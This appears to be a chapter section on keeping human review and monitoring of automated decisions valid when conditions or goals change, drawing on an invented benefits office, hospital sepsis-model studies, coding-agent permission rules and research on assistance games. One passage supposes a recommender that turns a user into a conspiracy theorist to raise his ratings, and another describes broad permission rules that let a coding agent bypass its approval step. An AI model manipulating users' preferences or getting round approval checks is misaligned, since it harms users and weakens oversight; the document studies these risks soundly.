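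## Keeping review valid when conditions or goals change

Suppose the income limit in the invented benefits office rises by £100 a month on 1 April. If nobody updates the model, it will keep refusing people who earn slightly more than the old limit, even though they now qualify. A reviewer who knows the old limit by heart may keep approving those refusals, because the income on the payslip matches the model's figure.

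Other changes do not affect the rules. A delivery company may open a depot nearby and pay its staff in a way the model has never processed, so the office receives different kinds of claims. Or the council that runs the office may decide that leaving an eligible family without money is worse than overpaying someone. The correct decision on each claim then stays the same, but the office wants its staff to look for different mistakes.

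Distribution shift is a change in the cases a system receives, or in how the features of those cases relate to the right answer. The term covers the delivery company and the new income limit, but not the council's decision, which no statistic about the claims would reveal.

| Change | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases arrive | The model on the new cases, and the risk score that picks claims for review | The eligibility rules, the reviewers' knowledge of them, and random audits |
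| The right answer changes | The model, the reviewers' habits, old training records, and the answer key for seeded errors | Random audits, if the auditors apply the new rule |
| The organisation wants something else | The weight on each kind of error, and with it the review threshold and the break-even point | Checks of fact, such as whether the model read the payslip correctly |

The new income limit also makes the test of the reviewers inaccurate. Suppose the office had planted a wrong payment to someone who earned £50 too much under the old limit. That payment is now correct, so a reviewer who approves it is right, but the test counts her approval as a missed error.

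A changed goal is harder to notice, because the office can still meet its old targets. Suppose it makes 15 wrong refusals and 5 wrong payments one day, and the reverse the next. If the office counts all errors equally, both days score 20. If a wrong refusal counts as five times as bad as a wrong payment, the first day scores 80 and the second 40.

### New errors among the claims nobody reads

Under the risk rule described earlier, reviewers in the invented office read the 100 riskiest claims, which contain 12 errors. The other 900 contain 8. When the delivery company arrives, the model reads its staff's weekly pay as monthly pay, so it underestimates their incomes and makes 20 wrong payments a day. It scores all these claims as low risk because they resemble ordinary claims from employed people with a payslip.

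| | Before the company arrives | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a day among the 100 claims that reviewers read | 12 | 12 |
| Errors a day among the other 900 | 8 | 28 |
| Errors that an audit of 50 of the 900 finds in ten days | About 4 | About 16 |

The office now makes twice as many errors, but the reviewers see the same number as before and their override rate stays the same. Their detection rate on seeded errors doesn't change either, because the office plants those errors in the queue that reviewers read.

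The audit does show the change. Each day, a caseworker decides 50 randomly chosen claims from the unreviewed 900. If the office raised an alarm whenever the audit found ten or more errors in ten days, it would have about a 95% chance of catching the change within the first ten days. False alarms would occur about once every two and a half years. About 11 of the 16 errors expected in those first ten days would involve the same employer, so the cause would be easy to find.

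These figures assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they caught only half the errors, they would find about 2 before the change and 8 after it. They would still see the rise but would underestimate how many errors the office makes, and the alarm would need a lower threshold.

Checking 50 claims a day for accuracy, at 20 minutes each, takes 16.7 hours, twice as long as the risk review itself. Auditing ten a day takes 3.3 hours, but finds about one error every ten days before the change and three after it. Even if the error rate had not changed, three or more errors would turn up in roughly one ten-day period in sixteen, so the smaller audit would need much longer to give a clear signal.

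Radiology has a similar plan for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists write reports on a random selection of the images the software called normal. It argues that waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

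### What hospitals learned from sepsis alerts

The mix of cases in hospitals changed suddenly in early 2020. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, with the threshold unchanged. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

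Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so this does not show that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

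The nurses noticed the change because it made more work for them. If the model had missed the new patients instead, they would have had no extra alerts to complain about. The invented office has this second kind of failure, which is harder to notice.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But performance varied widely between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally, so a good result elsewhere is not enough to set a review rule.

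The right answer can change too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model's second version learned from one definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. If a hospital adopts another definition, an alert that was right may become wrong even though nothing about the patient has changed.

Outcomes take time to arrive, so researchers have tried to detect shifts without them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compares the model's outputs over the past 14 days with its earlier outputs, without using data on who died. It flagged April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but not the pandemic period as a whole. It also detected changes in how often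 one hospital ordered two kinds of blood test. After those changes, the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease.

In a replay of data from 2019 and 2020, updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report a gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A gain that large means the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. They also warn that repeated updating can make a model forget older patterns or learn from the effects of its own predictions.

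A detected shift may be harmless, and misdiagnosing it can make matters worse. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes research by Roschewitz and colleagues on two changes that look alike, the arrival of different patients and a rise in how common a disease is. Adjusting a model's probabilities for one when the other has happened can make them less accurate. Monitoring accuracy is also no substitute for monitoring the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a test and reports that accuracy was a poor guide to whether the data had changed.

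In the benefits office, a daily count of weekly payslips could reveal the delivery company within days and would take no caseworker's time. But a similar count might change because of a harmless new letterhead, and it would not detect the new income limit, because the claims that arrive on 2 April look just like those of 31 March. To catch that change, the office needs a list of the rules its model depends on and someone whose job is to tell the developers when one changes.

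### Permissions that outlast their reasons

Conditions can also change after someone gives a standing approval. In January, a student might let a coding agent run any Python program while she does her homework. By September, she has a job, and the same laptop holds the password to her employer's customer database. The permission is still in the settings file, although she gave it when the laptop had nothing on it to protect.

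Such permissions are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule allowing shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a program such as Python, which runs whatever code it is given. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to permit almost anything. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

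Anthropic published these figures in support of its automated check. They show that many people who appear to have an approval step already let the agent bypass it for most purposes. They don't show how much harm the rules did, and some users may run the agent on a separate machine where it can't do much damage.

The broadest permission rules don't apply while the automated check is on, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches in a hurry to get past a blocked command may therefore reactivate a permission granted a year ago.

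Three remedies would tie an approval more closely to the reasons for it.

| Remedy | Coding agent | Benefits office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A rule lapses after 30 days, or after a week without use | An exemption from review ends after three months | A change on the second day can go unnoticed until the last |
| Limited scope | Python may run only in one project's folder, with no internet access | Only renewals with the same address and employer skip review | Narrow rules mean more prompts |
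| Renewed approval | The tool asks again when the agent gets a new model or access to new data | Review resumes when the model or an eligibility rule changes | Somebody has to list the changes that matter |

Scope limits are probably the most dependable of these, because they work even if nobody reads anything. Expiry and renewal add prompts, which people may approve out of habit. Someone with 20 rules that lapse every 30 days would get about 240 renewal requests a year, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of decisions a day that Anthropic says developers face. A request might get more attention if it showed what the rule had allowed since the last renewal, such as 412 commands, 3 of which changed files outside the project.

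### Telling a correction from a changed goal

A reviewer who overrides a decision may be correcting a mistake or rejecting the goal behind it. Suppose reviewers in the invented office start paying people whose claims arrived a few days after the deadline. They may be doing this because the model is misreading postmarks, because a postal strike delayed everyone's letters for two weeks, or because they think the deadline is too harsh.

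A reviewer who would still override the decision if the model had every fact right disagrees with the rule or with how the model applies it. Otherwise, she is correcting a factual mistake. The office can ask reviewers about this on the override screen, and it can also test for it by giving all eleven the same practice claim, three days late, with no excuse and no dispute about the dates. If only one reviewer pays it, she may have misunderstood the rule, but if eight do, people in the office disagree about its goal.

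The strike calls for a different response, because the office will want to restore the deadline when the post recovers. Mirsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a personal assistant that plans someone's busy week. The assistant has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints, notice when priorities change, and know when to ask. An exception for the strike should therefore have an end date, like any other standing approval.

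Even eight reviewers out of eleven aren't entitled to change the deadline. If they changed it through overrides, a late claimant's income would depend on which reviewer opened the file. The office should report the pattern to whoever has authority over the rule, who may have good reasons to keep it. If the rule does change, the office has to update the model, the review threshold and the seeded errors, and decide whether to reopen past refusals.

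The system can't represent some goals. For example, a reviewer may believe that the office should telephone people before refusing them. If the model can only output "pay" or "refuse", overrides won't teach it to suggest a call. Mirsky and colleagues argue that an agent needs to recognise when it can't represent what a person is trying to teach it. In a static design, a person has to notice this instead, perhaps by reading the reasons reviewers give.

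### Learning the goal from the person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a system that has to learn what its goal is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants by watching them act, assuming they act more or less optimally. In the cooperative version, which underlies the off-switch game, the person and the robot share a reward that depends on the state of the world, both of their actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants.

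The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. At every step, both see the state of the world, both act, and the robot revises its probabilities based on what the person did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and these probabilities to play its part in the best pair of strategies.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot initially considered every value of θ equally likely and assumed that the person was working as if alone, it would learn only that θ is below 0.5 and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9.

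The person can do better by making one paperclip and one staple. This loses 0.02, but a robot that recognises it as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the reward has no term for teaching or learning.

Under this approach, a review system would use each override as evidence about the goal as well as a correction to one case. If its estimate of how bad the office considers a wrong refusal were uncertain, it could send reviewers the claims whose outcome depends on that estimate, which a fixed threshold can't do.

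The original definition, however, assumes that θ is static. Suppose a system in the invented office must infer whether the office regards both kinds of error as equally bad or regards wrong refusals as worse. Each reviewer decision is twice as likely under one possibility as under the other. After 20 decisions that favour treating the errors equally, the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If the council then changes its policy, it takes 20 decisions in the other direction to bring the odds back to even. If the system allowed a 1% chance of a switch before each decision, it would favour the new policy after six.

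Recent theory allows more change than this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game between a person and an assistant in which the person's preference can differ in every round. It gives learning methods for both players that, in the long run, guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall from that 63% over *T* rounds grows as *T*^(3/4), which is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows as the square root of *T*, which is 0.01 a round over the same 10,000 rounds.

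These guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts, so preferences can change, but not in response to anything the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without this condition. The guarantees also require the person to follow a particular learning method, which would be a lot to ask of a benefits reviewer.

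### When the system influences what people want

People's preferences change in response to the systems they use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the system's actions change θ. Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his moment-to-moment ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

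Keeping Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it fails if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep him believing in conspiracies and pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once he is locked in, he may say he wants to stay that way.

They compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count. Besides Bob's preferences at each moment and at the start, these include his preferences at the end, those he would have had without the system, and a single set that somebody declares correct. Every option either rewards influence that he might not want or is too cautious. The most cautious option allows only actions that no version of Bob would consider worse than having no system, which in his case means the system does nothing. The deliberately simple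 examples prove that each option can fail but don't show how often it would.

The invented office has both problems. A reviewer who reads thousands of smoothly worded refusals may come to see a strict standard as normal. A system that inferred the office's goal from her later decisions would then be learning partly from its own influence on her. But a static system keeps applying its designers' preferences, much like the rule that locks Bob in, so it isn't neutral.

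*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that these methods assume people have a utility function, a single scale for ranking every outcome. The methods allow for uncertainty about which function someone has, but not about whether they have one. If some values can't be compared on one scale, there may be no correct θ to find. The council, the claimants and the taxpayers may never agree on how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong refusal. The council can still choose a number, but it would be making a decision rather than revealing a preference that a system could have discovered.

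For an office like this, the most practical use of the idea is probably a system that reports when recent overrides no longer fit the goal it was given and prompts the council to decide whether the goal has changed.

### Shifting work between person and machine

Adaptive automation can also be used to make a review step respond to changes in the reviewer. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people work on a flight simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored the engines. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring the automation poorly had to do so.

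Everyone was bad at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more failures than people who had left the engines to the automation throughout.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), people supervised several uncrewed vehicles and watched for changes on a map. The computer took over identifying targets only when a person was missing too many changes. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload than when the computer always identified the targets.

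A reviewer who misses seeded errors may therefore be bored and need more work, or overloaded and need less. The benefits office would also struggle to react quickly, because each reviewer gets only about one seeded error a day. A simple schedule, such as having reviewers decide a few claims from scratch in the middle of every shift, is more realistic. The 1996 experiment supports this, since giving the task back to everyone also worked.

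The experiments can't show whether the benefit lasts for months. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people or help them adapt. Only 11 followed people beyond a single episode, and in 23 nobody adapted. They looked for a wide range of methods and did not try to find every study, so 11 in 50 is only a rough guide to the field. But loss of skill and growing complacency take time to develop, so a single session would miss them. For example, a reviewer may pay attention the first time she gets a task back but no longer do so after dozens of times.

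### Predicting, auditing and blaming a rule that changes

A fixed review rule has advantages. Suppose the invented office refuses a claim in March without review, and the claimant appeals in September. If the office has changed its review rule four times since then, an auditor has to reconstruct which rule, model and income limit applied on the day of the refusal. After each change, reviewers also have to relearn where the model fails. If the rule learns, people may manipulate it. A fraudster could submit honest claims of one type until the system stopped sending that type to review.

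Moghaddam and Alipour recognise this trade-off. People can inspect a fixed rule, but it is brittle when conditions change. A learned policy can adapt to the person, but somebody has to decide what it may do and to whom. Almost none of the works they reviewed address that decision directly.

One worked example combines a fixed formula with learned policies in a factory aisle that people share with robots. The formula, which an auditor can read, sets how much room a robot must leave around a person. The formula stays fixed, but the distance it requires grows when the robot's forecast of that person's movements is less certain. Learned policies decide when a robot explains itself or asks a question, and in what order the robots enter a shared stretch of the aisle.

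The benefits office could write its review rule in the same way. If the daily audit found ten errors in ten days, every claim of the affected type would go to review. Full review would end only after caseworkers had found no such error in 100 consecutive claims of that type. The decision to end it has to rest on these reviewed claims, because the ordinary audit covers only unreviewed claims and would look normal as soon as the affected type moved into the queue. If the office recorded the date of each change, anyone could work out which claims needed review on a given day.

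Hospitals could control updates to a model much as the FDA's change plans do. *AEGIS* describes a system that tests each new version against limits set in advance. In its sepsis example, the system rejects a version that catches less than 65% of sepsis cases. It sends a version to clinicians if that version catches less than 66% of cases or correctly clears less than 60% of patients without sepsis. The example used public data to show how the controls behave, not whether the model was fit for use.

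All the versions are tested on the same 4,067 patients, which makes them easy to compare. But if doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, whichever version best matched the old definition would have an advantage on this test, so somebody also has to decide when the test is out of date.

Responsibility for such decisions is often unclear. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is based on interviews in which people commonly described models that had become less accurate. A change as small as new laboratory equipment can cause this.

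Keeping the rule fixed doesn't settle who is to blame for errors either. In the invented office, unseen errors rise from 8 to 28 a day, but the reviewers never saw the claims with those errors, the developer built the model before the delivery company arrived, and the manager who chose the threshold may have left. The log doesn't record a decision to keep the rule, because nobody made one. If a named manager had to look at the audit every three months and sign a decision to keep or change the rule, the office could ask that manager to explain it.
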